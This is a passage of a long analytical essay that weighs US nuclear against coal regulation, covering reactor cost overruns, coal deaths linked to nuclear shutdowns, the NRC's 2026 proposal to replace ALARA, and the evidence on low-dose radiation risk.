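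The Breakthrough Institute's *The Public Confidence Game* disputes the idea that most people deeply fear nuclear power. The institute, which campaigns for nuclear energy, reviewed fifty years of surveys and found that most respondents had hardly thought about the subject. "Don't know" was often the most common answer, and small changes in a question's wording greatly changed the responses. The price of petrol and worries about energy shortages predicted support better than anything else. Support fell faster in the years before Three Mile Island than afterwards.

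These findings don't necessarily conflict with Slovic's. Someone who rarely thinks about reactors may still rate them high on dread when a researcher asks. But a fear that people seldom think about is less likely to make Congress act. The Breakthrough Institute attributes the fall in support during the late 1970s to a decade of growing opposition among activists, journalists and Democratic politicians. If that is right, the rules were tightened in the early 1970s before most of the public had turned against nuclear power, and organised critics probably influenced the change more than general alarm did.

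The institute has an obvious interest in showing that relaxing the rules would not provoke a backlash. Still, the effect of wording on people's answers is hard to explain if everyone has firm views. In one of the institute's examples, adding the words "for electricity" to a question about nuclear energy often raises support substantially, which suggests that some people are partly thinking of weapons.

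### Fallout, distrust and cheap controls

Bomb tests had made many Americans worry about low levels of radiation before large reactors came into use. During the 1950s and early 1960s, the tests spread radioactive strontium around the world, and researchers found it in milk and children's teeth. The public argument over fallout was about the harm from small doses to millions of people, which routine releases from a reactor might also cause. Coal smoke had no comparable history, although its particles were doing far more damage.

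This probably had more influence on the limits for routine releases than either newness or the fear of accidents. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who worked at an AEC laboratory, estimated that about 16,000 more Americans would die of cancer each year if everyone received the average dose that federal guidance then allowed, 170 mrem a year. With 200 million people and the present risk of 5 deaths per 10,000 person-rem, the result is similar:

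200 million × 0.17 rem × 0.0005 ≈ 17,000 deaths a year

The arithmetic was reasonable, but reactors were giving the public far less than that dose. In the Oak Ridge calculation, the average neighbour of a pressurized-water reactor received about 0.004 mrem. The AEC proposed its much lower design guides in 1971, while the controversy continued.

Gofman and Tamplin also damaged the AEC's reputation, which was already poor among environmental groups. The agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and it had tested the weapons that produced the fallout. Congress split it up in 1974, and the NRC took over reactor regulation in January 1975. With that history, the NRC had good reason to avoid looking lenient toward the industry, whereas the EPA had no such history with coal.

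Margolis warned against giving distrust too much weight. People may distrust an official because they can't believe the reassurance, rather than the other way round. He noted that polls showed people still trusted doctors and scientists, yet reassuring reports from panels of these experts seemed to have little effect on disputes like the one over nuclear waste. But the AEC's conflict of interest was real, and members of Congress could object to it without being afraid of radiation.

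Regulators could respond to these pressures easily because reactor emissions were cheap to control. Most of the radioactivity in a reactor's routine emissions is in a stream of gas, which operators can hold in tanks or pass through charcoal until much of the radioactivity decays. Many reactors already released far less than the old limits allowed, so the AEC could propose its 5 mrem design guide without shutting them down. The EPA expected its 1989 limit to require no new equipment at reactors, whereas better filters for existing coal plants would have cost billions of dollars a year.

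Cost therefore supports part of Huber's theory, because the owners of old coal plants had much more to lose from strict rules and so had more reason to fight them. But it also weakens the claim that the tight limits on reactor emissions show an unusual fear of new technology. Regulators could set those limits very low because meeting them cost so little, and they might have done the same for any industry that could comply as easily.

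## Did strict nuclear rules lead to more deaths from coal?

Strict nuclear rules probably led to more deaths from coal in the United States, perhaps a few thousand a year around 2000. That is a rough guess, because regulation was only one of several reasons reactors became expensive, and slower growth in electricity use would have stopped many of them anyway.

The argument is that strict rules make reactors cost more, which stops companies from building or running them, so coal plants supply the missing electricity and their smoke kills people. The harm from smoke is well established. American coal killed about 13 people per terawatt-hour from 1999 to 2020. It is less clear how much the rules raised costs, how many reactors were stopped by the higher costs, and whether coal replaced the lost electricity.

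Some of the best-known research examines Germany's reactor closures. Politicians chose to close those reactors, so the research doesn't measure the effects of strict safety rules. Reactors that safety regulators kept shut and reactors that companies never finished are better evidence.

### How much of the cost came from regulation?

American reactors begun in the late 1960s took about seven years to build, and those begun in the late 1970s took more than twelve. Over the same period, the overnight cost, which is the cost of construction without interest, rose from about $1,060 per kilowatt to more than $4,700 in 2004 dollars, according to *Perspectives on nuclear power* (Weibezahn, Steigerwald and colleagues, 2026). Scott Grout, a newsletter writer who defends nuclear power, calls the cost problem "substantially a creation of the environmental movement itself".

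The engineering evidence points to a smaller role for regulation. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) compares 61 cost items for a standard Westinghouse plant in 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, caused 72 percent of the increase. Strict rules would raise these costs by requiring people to document and check the work, but bad planning would raise them too. The government database behind the figures lists both kinds of cause: new safety rules, constant redesign to meet them, construction that began before the drawings were ready, and low morale.

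Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to separate the causes of rising costs for one structure, the containment building. They attributed about 30 percent of the increase to safety staff interrupting work on site. The rest came mainly from redesign and from a decline in workers' output that no rule required. The 30 percent figure probably understates the cost of safety, since some of the redesign also served safety. It also depends on the researchers' judgement about what caused each change, and the containment building made up only 3 to 4 percent of the plant's cost.

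The article gives the 30 percent figure for 1976 to 2017, but the figure seems to fit the years before 1987 better. According to the article's other figures, a thicker steel shell in a later design accounts for more than half of the total increase. Eash-Gates and colleagues count that as research and development.

Slow work was a large part of the problem before 1987. The rate at which workers installed steel fell by 40 percent in eleven years, and the rate for concrete fell by half. Productivity fell five to six times as fast as in the rest of the construction industry. It dropped sharply just after Three Mile Island, which suggests that new rules contributed. But workers at six plants blamed 27 percent of their wasted time on missing tools and materials, which better management could have fixed under any rules.

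Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, modelled who caused the extra cost of a typical American plant finished in 1987, compared with a well-built one of the same design. The typical plant cost $2.53 billion before interest and took just over eight years, compared with $1.46 billion and six years for the well-built one. With interest, the cost gap was $1.31 billion.

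| Who caused the extra cost | Share of extra cost | Share of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Designers and managers | 41% | 28% |
| Construction subcontractors | 26% | 19% |
| Nuclear regulator | 22% | 13% |
| Equipment suppliers | 11% | 40% |

These shares depend heavily on assumptions. If the subcontractors are of medium skill instead of somewhat better, their share of the cost rises from 26 to 38 percent. The model also uses a 4 percent interest rate, far below what companies paid in the 1980s, so it understates the cost of delay from any cause.

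A more serious limit of the 22 percent figure is that both plants faced the rules of the 1980s, so the comparison leaves out whatever those rules added to the cost of both. Regulation therefore probably accounts for more than 22 percent of the whole rise since the late 1960s, but nobody has measured its share well.

The same comparison suggests that strict rules did not make high costs inevitable. The typical plant cost 74 percent more than the well-built one under the same regulator and with the same design. Forsyth and colleagues also cite a government analysis of 67 reactors that found overnight costs were 35 percent lower when the power company managed construction itself.

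### Countries that kept building

France built its standard reactors in about six years each at fairly stable cost, and nuclear power's share of its electricity rose from under 10 percent in 1973 to more than 65 percent in 1990. The design came from Westinghouse, so American plants didn't take twice as long because of a difference in technology. South Korea also built standard designs under consistent government direction, and Weibezahn and colleagues say it learned to build them more cheaply.

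In 2016 Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus of the Breakthrough Institute collected overnight costs, which exclude interest during construction, for 349 reactors in seven countries. They found that costs had risen much more slowly in most of the other countries than in the United States, and had fallen in South Korea, and concluded that rising costs were not inherent in nuclear technology. Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler replied that overnight costs leave out the interest that builds up during long delays, and that nobody outside the Korean industry had checked its figures. Eash-Gates and colleagues make a similar point about data from China, Japan and South Korea.

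The critics are right about the data, but construction times are hard to misreport, and the difference between the two countries is large. That difference suggests that changing the rules did more damage than their strictness. The NRC ordered a long series of design changes while plants were half built, and each change could mean tearing out finished work. In France a single state-owned company ordered reactors in batches and dealt with one set of requirements for each batch. The two countries also differed in financing, politics and the number of companies involved, so we can't use the comparison to measure the effect of regulation alone.

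### Slow demand and high interest rates

American companies cancelled more than 100 planned reactors between 1972 and 1984. Forty percent of all cancellations came before the accident at Three Mile Island, according to a finding cited in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024). Between 1980 and 1984, after the accident, companies abandoned 32 reactors that were already under construction, compared with three in all the years before.

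One reason was that people used less electricity than the companies had expected. Until 1973 demand had grown by about 7 percent a year, which doubles it in a decade, but growth then slowed to 2 or 3 percent. At 2.5 percent, demand rises only 28 percent in a decade, so a company that had planned for the old rate would have sold about a third less than it expected.

Interest rates also rose steeply around 1980. If a company borrows evenly over the construction period, the interest it owes by the end, as a percentage of the overnight cost, is

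| | 7 percent interest | 12 percent interest |
|---|---|---|
| 7 years to build | 28% | 53% |
| 12 years to build | 54% | 113% |

A five-year delay and a rise in interest rates each add about 25 points alone, but 85 together. Rules that delayed construction were therefore much more expensive in 1980 than they would have been ten years earlier, and the effects of delay and interest rates can't be fully separated.

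Coal plants had some of the same problems. The National Academies' *Risks of Energy Systems*, from around 1980, puts the time from planning to operation at 8 to 10 years for fossil-fuel plants and 10 to 12 for nuclear ones. It adds that requiring new plants to have the best available pollution controls raised construction costs by about 25 percent. This requirement did not make old coal plants more expensive.

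Even a reactor that a company didn't need to meet new demand could have saved lives. Nuclear fuel is cheap, so once the reactor was running, its owner would have used it and burned less coal. But when a company dropped a reactor because demand was growing slowly, strict rules didn't cause the resulting coal deaths.

### When safety problems shut reactors in Tennessee and Alabama

The closest test of the argument comes from 1985, when the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, shut down its Browns Ferry and Sequoyah nuclear plants over safety problems. The NRC did not let them restart until TVA had dealt with those problems, which took years. Severnini (2014), in *Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health*, studied the health of babies near the coal plants that replaced the lost electricity.

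The Paradise coal plant in Kentucky supplied about a quarter of the replacement power, according to Science News' *When coal replaces a cleaner energy source, health is on the line*. Babies born nearby in the 18 months after the nuclear shutdown were about 5 percent smaller than those born in the 18 months before. Severnini found no such change near coal plants whose output had stayed the same, so a region-wide cause, such as a weak economy, is an unlikely explanation.

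The size of the effect is less certain. Eagle News' *Surge in coal pollution led to smaller newborns* gives it as both 134 grams and 5.4 percent, but 134 grams is only 4 percent of an average newborn's weight of about 3,300 grams. Even 134 grams is surprisingly large, since smoking throughout pregnancy reduces birth weight by about 200 grams.

The air near Paradise still met the federal limit of the time, so the extra smoke that harmed babies was legal, while regulators kept reactors shut because of the risk of accidents. Severnini concluded that excessive scrutiny of one group of plants can increase pollution from another. His results support that, but they can't show that the scrutiny was excessive in this case. Browns Ferry had a serious fire in 1975, and nobody knows what would have happened if its reactors had kept running. The study also measured birth weight rather than deaths.

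### Japan and Germany after Fukushima

All of Japan's reactors had stopped by May 2012, fourteen months after the Fukushima accident. At first they stayed shut mainly because national and local leaders would not let them restart after routine inspections. After new safety standards took effect in July 2013, regulators also kept reactors shut. The first reactor to restart under those standards did so in August 2015.

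Power companies bought more coal, gas and oil, and electricity prices rose. In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) looked for deaths from cold among people who had cut back on heating. Each region had one power company, and the government controlled its prices. Prices rose 38 percent in the Tokyo region, which had got 28 percent of its electricity from nuclear power, but only 14 percent in Okinawa, which had used none. They used these differences to test whether cold months became deadlier where prices had risen more.

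Neidell and colleagues' *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* estimates that the shutdown caused at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities with 28 percent of Japan's population. If the rest of the country responded in the same way, the total was more than 4,500. The paper also cites 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. The recorded number of deaths linked to the evacuation has since risen to about 2,300, so the shutdown killed more people than the accident only if the national figure is roughly right. The effect may have been smaller in the rural north, which burns more kerosene for heat than the big cities do.

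Cold caused these deaths, and deaths from the extra smoke would add to them. The number of deaths also depended on who paid for the replacement fuel. If the government had helped poor households with their bills, it could have prevented many of the deaths without restarting a reactor.

In Germany the decision was purely political. Three days after the Fukushima accident, the government cancelled plans to extend the lives of its reactors. It immediately closed almost half of them and agreed to close the rest by 2022. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) used hourly records from power plants to estimate how each one would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity.

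Jarvis and colleagues first estimated that Germany's reactor closures cost $12 billion a year. More than 70 percent of that came from 1,100 extra deaths a year, a figure that Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes from the paper. In the journal version (2022), they lowered the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, but still concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to consider the closures worthwhile. This is strong evidence that closing working reactors in a country with many coal plants leads to more deaths. The estimates don't measure the cost of a safety rule, because the German reactors could have kept running under the existing rules.

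Coal doesn't always replace lost nuclear power. When the San Onofre plant in California closed in 2012, gas plants in the state made up for most of the lost output, and gas causes far fewer deaths than coal.

### Reactors that nobody built

Estimates for reactors that were never built are much larger and much less reliable. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, found that after Chernobyl the number of reactors grew more slowly in the 34 countries that have had them. The average drop was 0.301 reactors per country each year. Over 38 years, that comes to

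0.301 × 34 × 38 ≈ 389 missing reactors

Satellite data showed that the air in nearby cities became cleaner after a nuclear plant opened. From this, Makarin and colleagues calculated that each new plant would save about 816,000 years of life, and that the world had lost 318 million years of life because other plants were never built. They warned readers not to take the number literally.

This estimate is almost certainly far too high. It multiplies 389 missing reactors by a benefit of 816,000 years of life per plant, but a plant often has several reactors. If the missing reactors had come into use at a steady rate and each had made 7 terawatt-hours a year, they would have generated about 52,000 terawatt-hours by now. The estimate therefore implies that coal costs 6,100 years of life per terawatt-hour, or some 600 deaths at about ten years per death. That is 25 times the usual estimate for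 European coal.

Chernobyl also came too late to explain the 173 reactors that Makarin and colleagues counted as missing in the United States. Companies there had placed no new orders since 1978 and had cancelled more than 100 reactors by 1984, two years before the accident.

Their evidence on politics is more useful. Fossil-fuel companies' campaign donations rose by about 40 percent, relative to other companies', in the election cycle of the accident. Members of Congress who received such donations then voted against nuclear power more often, which they had not done before. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by mining unions began to give more speeches against nuclear power. These are correlations, but they suggest that competitors used the accident to make policy more hostile to nuclear power.

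Halting construction can also make accidents more likely. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* reports that construction delays in democracies kept older, less safe plants running longer. If so, overly strict rules for new reactors could offset some of the safety they add.

Poberejsky and Gex compared the United States with a weighted mix of other countries and estimated that, without the Three Mile Island accident, the country would have 200 more reactors today. Based on patent records, they also assumed that reactors would be about three times as powerful. Under those conditions, nuclear power would have replaced all coal by 2002 and prevented 2.3 million deaths between 1979 and 2020.

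That averages 56,000 deaths a year, about as many as Henneman attributed to all American coal smoke in 1999. Coal smoke probably killed more people each year in the 1980s, but new reactors would have replaced coal only gradually, so an average this high is hard to believe. No country has built reactors three times as powerful as today's, even where Three Mile Island had little effect. The scenario also removes the accident and the public reaction to it, not just the stricter rules that followed.

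### What the estimate of 1.8 million lives assumes

The best-known figure in this debate comes from the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen, who estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths worldwide between 1971 and 2009. They also estimated that it could prevent another 420,000 to 7 million by mid-century. These deaths are inferred rather than observed, because they compared the real world with a hypothetical one in which fossil-fuel plants had generated all of nuclear power's electricity.

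They assumed that coal would have replaced nearly all of it and gas only a little. They also applied death rates based on Markandya and Wilkinson's figures for European plants to every country and every year. Reactors generated roughly 65,000 terawatt-hours in that period, so at about 28 deaths per terawatt-hour the toll is

65,000 × 28 ≈ 1.8 million deaths

With the American average of 13 deaths, the result is about 850,000. It would be lower still if people had used less electricity or if gas had replaced more of the nuclear output. The choice of fuel also accounts for much of the wide range for the future, because the low figure is for replacing nuclear power with gas and the high one is for replacing it with coal.

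The estimate is good evidence that nuclear power has saved many lives. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* cites a similar finding by the National Research Council, that replacing all American reactors with coal plants in 2005 would have caused thousands more deaths that year. But neither figure measures how many coal deaths strict rules led to, because both compare existing reactors, most of which ran under strict rules, with no reactors at all.

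### What looser rules might have saved

Companies cancelled about 100 reactors in the United States. By a rough calculation, one of these reactors would have prevented about 150 deaths a year if it had run from 1999 to 2007, made 7 terawatt-hours a year and replaced coal power that caused 22 deaths per terawatt-hour. It is unknown how many of the 100 would have been finished under looser rules. A middle case would assume that rules stopped 22 percent of them, matching the regulator's share of extra costs, although a share of costs doesn't measure how many reactors the rules stopped.

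Looser rules would also have applied to the 100 or so reactors that did open and might have made accidents more likely at all of them. The last column shows how often a Chernobyl-scale accident, with 16,000 deaths, would have to happen to cancel the benefit.

| Extra reactors finished | Coal deaths prevented a year | Accident rate that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,500 | 1 in 1,100 reactor-years |
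| 22 | 3,400 | 1 in 580 reactor-years |
| 50 | 7,700 | 1 in 310 reactor-years |

If coal particles are only as deadly as other fine particles, the number of deaths prevented falls by about half, and accidents would need to be only half as frequent to offset them.

Defenders of strict rules reply that nuclear power has a good safety record because of those rules. Reactors of the Chernobyl type have had one catastrophic accident in about 550 reactor-years. The table shows that if looser rules had made American reactors that dangerous, the extra accidents would have cancelled the whole benefit in the middle case. But this assumption is extreme, because American reactors would still have had containment buildings, which few critics of the NRC wanted to remove. If looser rules had led to one such accident in 5,000 reactor-years, several times the world's historical rate, 122 reactors would have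 caused about 390 deaths a year, far fewer than the 3,400 they prevented.

Strict rules may also have helped reactors produce more electricity, a benefit that the table leaves out. American reactors ran at about 60 percent of their capacity until 1985 and at about 90 percent by 2000. The extra output equalled that of more than 30 new reactors. Weibezahn and colleagues attribute the increase to better maintenance and better management of shutdowns, and the industry took both more seriously after Three Mile Island. Market reforms in the 1990s also helped, so safety rules can account for only part of the improvement.

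By 2020, American coal killed about 2 people per terawatt-hour, down from 22. The same 22 extra reactors would then have prevented only about 300 deaths a year, and one Chernobyl-scale accident every 6,000 reactor-years would have cancelled that benefit. By fitting scrubbers years earlier, coal plants could also have prevented most of the deaths that more reactors could have prevented around 2000.

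## If the two standards are inconsistent, which one should change?

An inconsistency between two standards shows that at least one is wrong, but not which one. For most of the past fifty years, the bigger mistake was that the rules on coal smoke were too loose, because fairly cheap controls could have prevented thousands of deaths a year. Some nuclear rules are probably too strict. Since 2025 the federal government has been loosening both sets of rules.

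Suppose, with made-up numbers, that reactor owners must spend $50 million for each death they prevent, while coal plants could prevent a death for $1 million but don't have to. Moving the money from reactors to coal plants would save 50 lives for each one lost. The government could end the inconsistency by making coal plants spend $50 million per death prevented, or by letting reactors stop at $1 million. The right choice depends on how much preventing a death is worth. At about $9 million, close to the value that both the NRC and the EPA have used, the reactor rule is too strict, the coal rule is too loose, and both should change.

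### Three answers

People who would loosen the nuclear rules argue mainly that when strict rules stop a reactor from being built, coal plants supply the power instead and more people die. The argument is strongest for rules that add years to construction and weakest for limits on routine releases, which reactors can meet cheaply. It also weakens as coal plants become cleaner or close.

The case for tightening the coal rules does not depend on how dangerous reactors or low doses of radiation are. The scrubbers at the Keystone plant prevented about 560 deaths a year, a benefit of about $5 billion annually if preventing each death is valued at $9 million. Scrubbers for a plant of that size cost roughly $1 billion to build. Regulators should have required them decades earlier.

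Others would keep both standards because the risks differ in kind. Regulators can correct a loose limit on smoke later, but they can't learn about meltdowns by trial and error. Equal spending per death prevented also leads to unequal limits whenever one industry can reduce its emissions more cheaply than the other, so a tight limit on xenon from reactors and a looser one on radium from coal ash could both be right. These are good reasons for different rules, but they can't justify leaving out a scrubber whose benefits would be several times its cost.

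### What the NRC has proposed

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on 23 May 2025. It set a goal of 400 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2050, up from about 100 in 2024, and gave the NRC 18 months to overhaul its rules. The order also directed the agency to reconsider LNT and ALARA, and to consider "determinate" limits, under which a company would only have to show that doses stayed below a fixed number.

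In its answer, published on 1 July 2026, the NRC kept the linear model because it had found no alternative with enough scientific support to regulate by. It also rejected determinate limits for cancer, citing a 2020 analysis that concluded that a threshold for cancer, if one exists, is no higher than 1 rem. Workers may currently receive up to 5 rem a year, so a limit set safely below such a threshold would be much stricter.

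The main changes concern what happens below the limits:

| Subject | Present rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for the public | 100 mrem a year | The same, with higher limits possible case by case |
| Level for routine releases | 10 mrem a year | 25 mrem a year, or more if the company justifies it |
| Limit for workers | 5 rem a year | Up to 10 rem in one year if the five-year average stays within 5 |
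| Doses below the limits | ALARA | Set precautions that begin at set doses |

The NRC calls the last of these a "graded approach". For example, workers are trained at an expected dose of 100 mrem a year and personally monitored at 500 mrem. The 25 mrem level for routine releases is a trigger for action rather than a strict limit. A company that exceeded it would have to consider cost-effective corrections. If there were none, it could propose a higher level for itself, below 100 mrem.

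NRC chairman Ho Nieh said in the agency's announcement that "our radiation dose limits remain unchanged". His statement is true of the main limits but omits the higher level for releases and the case-by-case exceptions for the public.

The present 10 mrem level covers releases to air from other licensees, while power reactors follow the design guide of 5 mrem. That guide exists to put a number on ALARA, so it would have little purpose once ALARA was removed. But the EPA's separate limit of 25 mrem would still apply to reactors, and the NRC can't change it, so reactor owners could make little use of the option to go above 25 mrem unless the EPA also changed its limit.

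The NRC has missed the order's deadline for this rule. In February 2026 it planned to publish the final version on 23 November, the last day allowed. By September it had moved the date to 17 February 2027, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), and it had published no final rule by early December. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Department of Energy had already dropped ALARA from its own radiation rules in January 2026 without a direct replacement, partly to reduce "economic and operational burdens".

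### Is ALARA the problem?

The NRC objects to how companies and inspectors apply ALARA. The principle requires only reasonable dose reductions, but the agency thinks plants are now expected to use any available method, however small the benefit. Companies also complain that "reasonable" is subjective, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

Five years earlier, in 2021, the NRC had rejected three petitions to abandon LNT. The petitions, which it received in 2015, were based on the idea that small doses of radiation are good for people. The NRC said that there was no compelling evidence for this and that ALARA had never required companies to reduce doses to the absolute minimum. The agency still accepts that description of ALARA but now thinks that the practice has departed from it.

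The proposal's evidence includes an NRC finding on how much nuclear companies will spend to avoid a person-rem. Companies set their own figures, which vary widely and are generally well above the NRC's value, now $5,200. Some of the excess therefore comes from companies' own policies. The companies may be trying to avoid enforcement, lawsuits or trouble with their workers, and deleting a word from the regulations would not remove all of those motives. The proposal would also let companies keep their existing programmes.

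It would have been simpler to keep ALARA and state that no one has to spend more than $5,200 to avoid each person-rem. The NRC considered clarifying the principle but doubted that this would settle the problem for long. It may be right, because the rule on routine releases has had a cost test since 1975 and companies still overspend elsewhere. But a firm price would have addressed the overspending more directly than new dose levels do.

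### The evidence on low doses

A rough calculation shows how large a study would have to be to detect the effect of a small dose. Suppose that researchers follow N people for life, each of whom receives a dose of D rem, and know exactly how many cancer deaths to expect without it. At 5 deaths per 10,000 person-rem, the extra deaths number 0.0005 × D × N. With 20 percent of people dying of solid cancers anyway, the ordinary number varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.4 × √N. For the extra deaths to be twice that,

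N = (0.8 ÷ 0.0005D)² ≈ 2.6 million ÷ D²

| Dose to each person | People needed |
|---|---|
| 10 rem | 26,000 |
| 1.75 rem (25 mrem a year for 70 years) | 840,000 |
| 1 rem | 2.6 million |
| 0.1 rem | 260 million |

A real study would need more than 840,000 people, because smoking, diet and income also affect cancer rates and researchers never know the baseline exactly. No reactor has even that many neighbours who all receive 25 mrem a year. Studies of people living near plants therefore can't show whether the proposed level is harmful.

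Nuclear workers are a better group to study because their employers have measured their doses for decades. The International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS) follows about 310,000 of them in France, Britain and the United States. In its 2023 results, the death rate from solid cancers rose by about 0.5 percent for each rem. The average worker had received only about 2 rem, but some had received much more, which made the effect easier to detect. Among workers with less than 10 rem in total, the estimated increase per rem was about twice as large, though less certain.

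These results can be checked against the coefficient that regulators use. If 20 percent of people die of solid cancers and each rem raises that by 0.5 percent, the extra risk is

0.20 × 0.005 = 0.001 per rem

or 10 deaths per 10,000 person-rem, twice the usual figure of 5. The International Commission on Radiological Protection halves the risk seen in the atomic-bomb survivors when it applies it to low doses, on the theory that cells repair slow damage better. INWORKS gives little support for halving it. The study lacks direct data on most workers' smoking, but leaving out lung cancer hardly changed the result, so smoking is unlikely to explain it.

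A larger American project, the Million Person Study, is still under way. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026), the results of both studies so far support a linear relationship between dose and some types of cancer, even at low doses. In the same article, Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University, calls the NRC's response generally consistent with the science but objects that the agency does not acknowledge key studies supporting LNT.

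None of this shows what happens at 5 or 25 mrem a year. But the newer evidence makes a safe threshold less likely than it seemed when the NRC adopted LNT in 1991, so it is a weak basis for loosening the rules. A better argument for the proposal is that even if LNT is exactly right, companies now spend more to avoid some doses than avoiding them is worth.

### What the change would save

The NRC expects its proposal to save the industry $9.53 million a year and to save federal and state regulators about $950,000 more. That is very little. Even if all the industry's savings went to power reactors, which generated 785 terawatt-hours in 2025, they would come to

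$9.53 million ÷ 785 billion kilowatt-hours ≈ 0.001 cents per kilowatt-hour

The thousandth of a cent saved by dropping ALARA won't lead any company to build a reactor instead of a gas or coal plant. If ALARA were an important reason for the high cost of American nuclear power, dropping it should save far more.

The estimate may miss the main benefit, though. Nieh told reporters that he did not expect major changes at existing large reactors but that clearer rules could help companies design and build small ones faster (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). A thinner shield or a smaller building could be worth much more on a new design than on a plant that is already built. The NRC has not estimated this benefit.

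The health cost would probably be small too. If every American reactor raised its routine releases by the same proportion as the new level, two and a half times, and each had started at the level of the Oak Ridge model reactor, the extra toll would be

94 × 0.0065 × 1.5 ≈ 0.9 deaths a year

Workers matter more because they receive much larger doses than people living near the plants. The NRC's price is $5,200 per person-rem, so the total saving of about $10.5 million a year is worth about 2,000 person-rem, or somewhat less after inflation. American reactor workers together receive roughly 6,000 person-rem a year. If their doses rose by a third, the rule would do more harm than good at that price.

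Bahadori reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. He called the savings "quite small" and thought workers who felt less safe might demand higher pay, which could cancel out the savings. He also gave a political reason for keeping the very low release targets, since they make it easy to rebut claims that reactors are harming their neighbours. If he is right, a target that prevents almost no cancers could still help the industry by maintaining public support.

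Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University, favours the graded approach but objects to some of its details. She would start personal monitoring at 100 mrem a year instead of 500, and she thinks it makes no sense to let workers exceed the annual limit without tracking their lifetime dose. She also worries that employers might reward workers for accepting higher doses. The NRC wants to remove subjectivity, but she suspects some of the changes only introduce a different kind.

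The motive for the changes is also politically disputed. The NRC's proposal cites competition in energy-intensive technologies such as artificial intelligence as one reason for urgency. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argued in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) that governments were undermining nuclear regulation for the benefit of AI. The motive doesn't determine whether 25 mrem is a sensible level, but a deadline tied to an industry's demand for electricity is a reason to check the agency's reasoning more carefully than usual.

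Other changes could affect accidents more. A second proposal, also published on 1 July, would revise reactor licensing, safety oversight and the rules on where companies may build. In November the NRC announced a rule that focuses its independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards on novel designs and issues important to safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). That committee drafted the first numerical safety goals in 1980. A small increase in the chance of a meltdown would outweigh any change in routine releases. If looser licensing rules caused one extra Chernobyl-scale accident in 100,000 reactor-years, the expected toll from 94 reactors would be about 15 deaths a year, many times the 0.9 above.

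### Judging reactors as the EPA judges air pollutants

Danish, Stein and Libus proposed in 2024 that the NRC judge reactors the way the EPA judges hazardous air pollutants. The EPA used that method for radionuclides in 1989, with 1 in 10,000 as its benchmark for the most exposed person's lifetime cancer risk. A common method would make it much easier to see whether the government treats two industries differently.

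Making the two standards consistent would not necessarily loosen the nuclear rules. The table converts several standards to a risk over 70 years, using 5 deaths per 10,000 person-rem for the radiation doses, and adds the average American's risk from coal smoke.

| Standard or source | Yearly dose or risk | Risk over 70 years (per 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| EPA benchmark for hazardous air pollutants | About 3 mrem | 1 |
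| NRC safety goal for cancer | 2 in a million | 1.4 |
| NRC design guide for reactor releases to air | 5 mrem | 1.8 |
| NRC level for other licensees' releases to air | 10 mrem | 3.5 |
| NRC proposed level for releases | 25 mrem | 9 |
| NRC limit for the public | 100 mrem | 35 |
| Coal smoke in 2020 | 5 in a million | 3.4 |
| Coal smoke, average for 1999–2020 | 68 in a million | 48 |

The safety goal for cancer is already close to the EPA's benchmark, so adopting the EPA's method would barely change how much accident risk the NRC accepts. The method would be stricter than the new proposal on routine releases. A neighbour who received 25 mrem every year would have nine times the risk that the EPA presumes acceptable. Few people, if any, would receive that much for a lifetime, and the EPA's benchmark is not a rigid limit, but the proposal still moves away from the EPA's approach.

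Coal does worst under this method. From 1999 to 2020, its smoke exposed the average American to nearly fifty times the benchmark risk. The EPA's test is meant to protect the most exposed person, whose risk must have been even higher. A common method would therefore do the most good if it covered coal's whole plume, including particles.

For reactors, the method gives too little weight to small risks spread over millions of people, which account for most of Chernobyl's projected deaths. It also covers only health, so the NRC would still need another way to deal with evacuations and contaminated land.

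### How far the coal rules had tightened

By 2024 the limits on coal plants were much stricter than in the 1970s. In 2012 the EPA issued the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards, which applied to old plants as well as new ones and so ended much of the old plants' advantage.

| Rule | Particles (pounds per million British thermal units) | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 0.1 | New plants |
| 2012 | 0.03 | Existing plants |
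| 2024 | 0.01 | Existing plants |

The 1971 limit meant releasing about 1 percent of the ash, so the 2012 limit allows about 0.3 percent and the 2024 limit about 0.1 percent. For the Oak Ridge model plant, the 2024 limit works out to roughly 300 tonnes a year, compared with 25,000 tonnes at the 1972 average. The neighbours' radiation dose from coal falls roughly in proportion, to well under 1 mrem a year, although nobody wrote the rules to reduce radiation.

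The 2012 rules also limited acid gases, and many plants could comply by cutting sulphur dioxide to 0.2 pounds per million British thermal units, a sixth of what a new plant could release under the 1971 rules. This mattered more than the limit on ash because sulphur dioxide forms most of the deadly particles. The EPA expected the rules to cost $9.6 billion a year and prevent between 4,200 and 11,000 deaths a year, or

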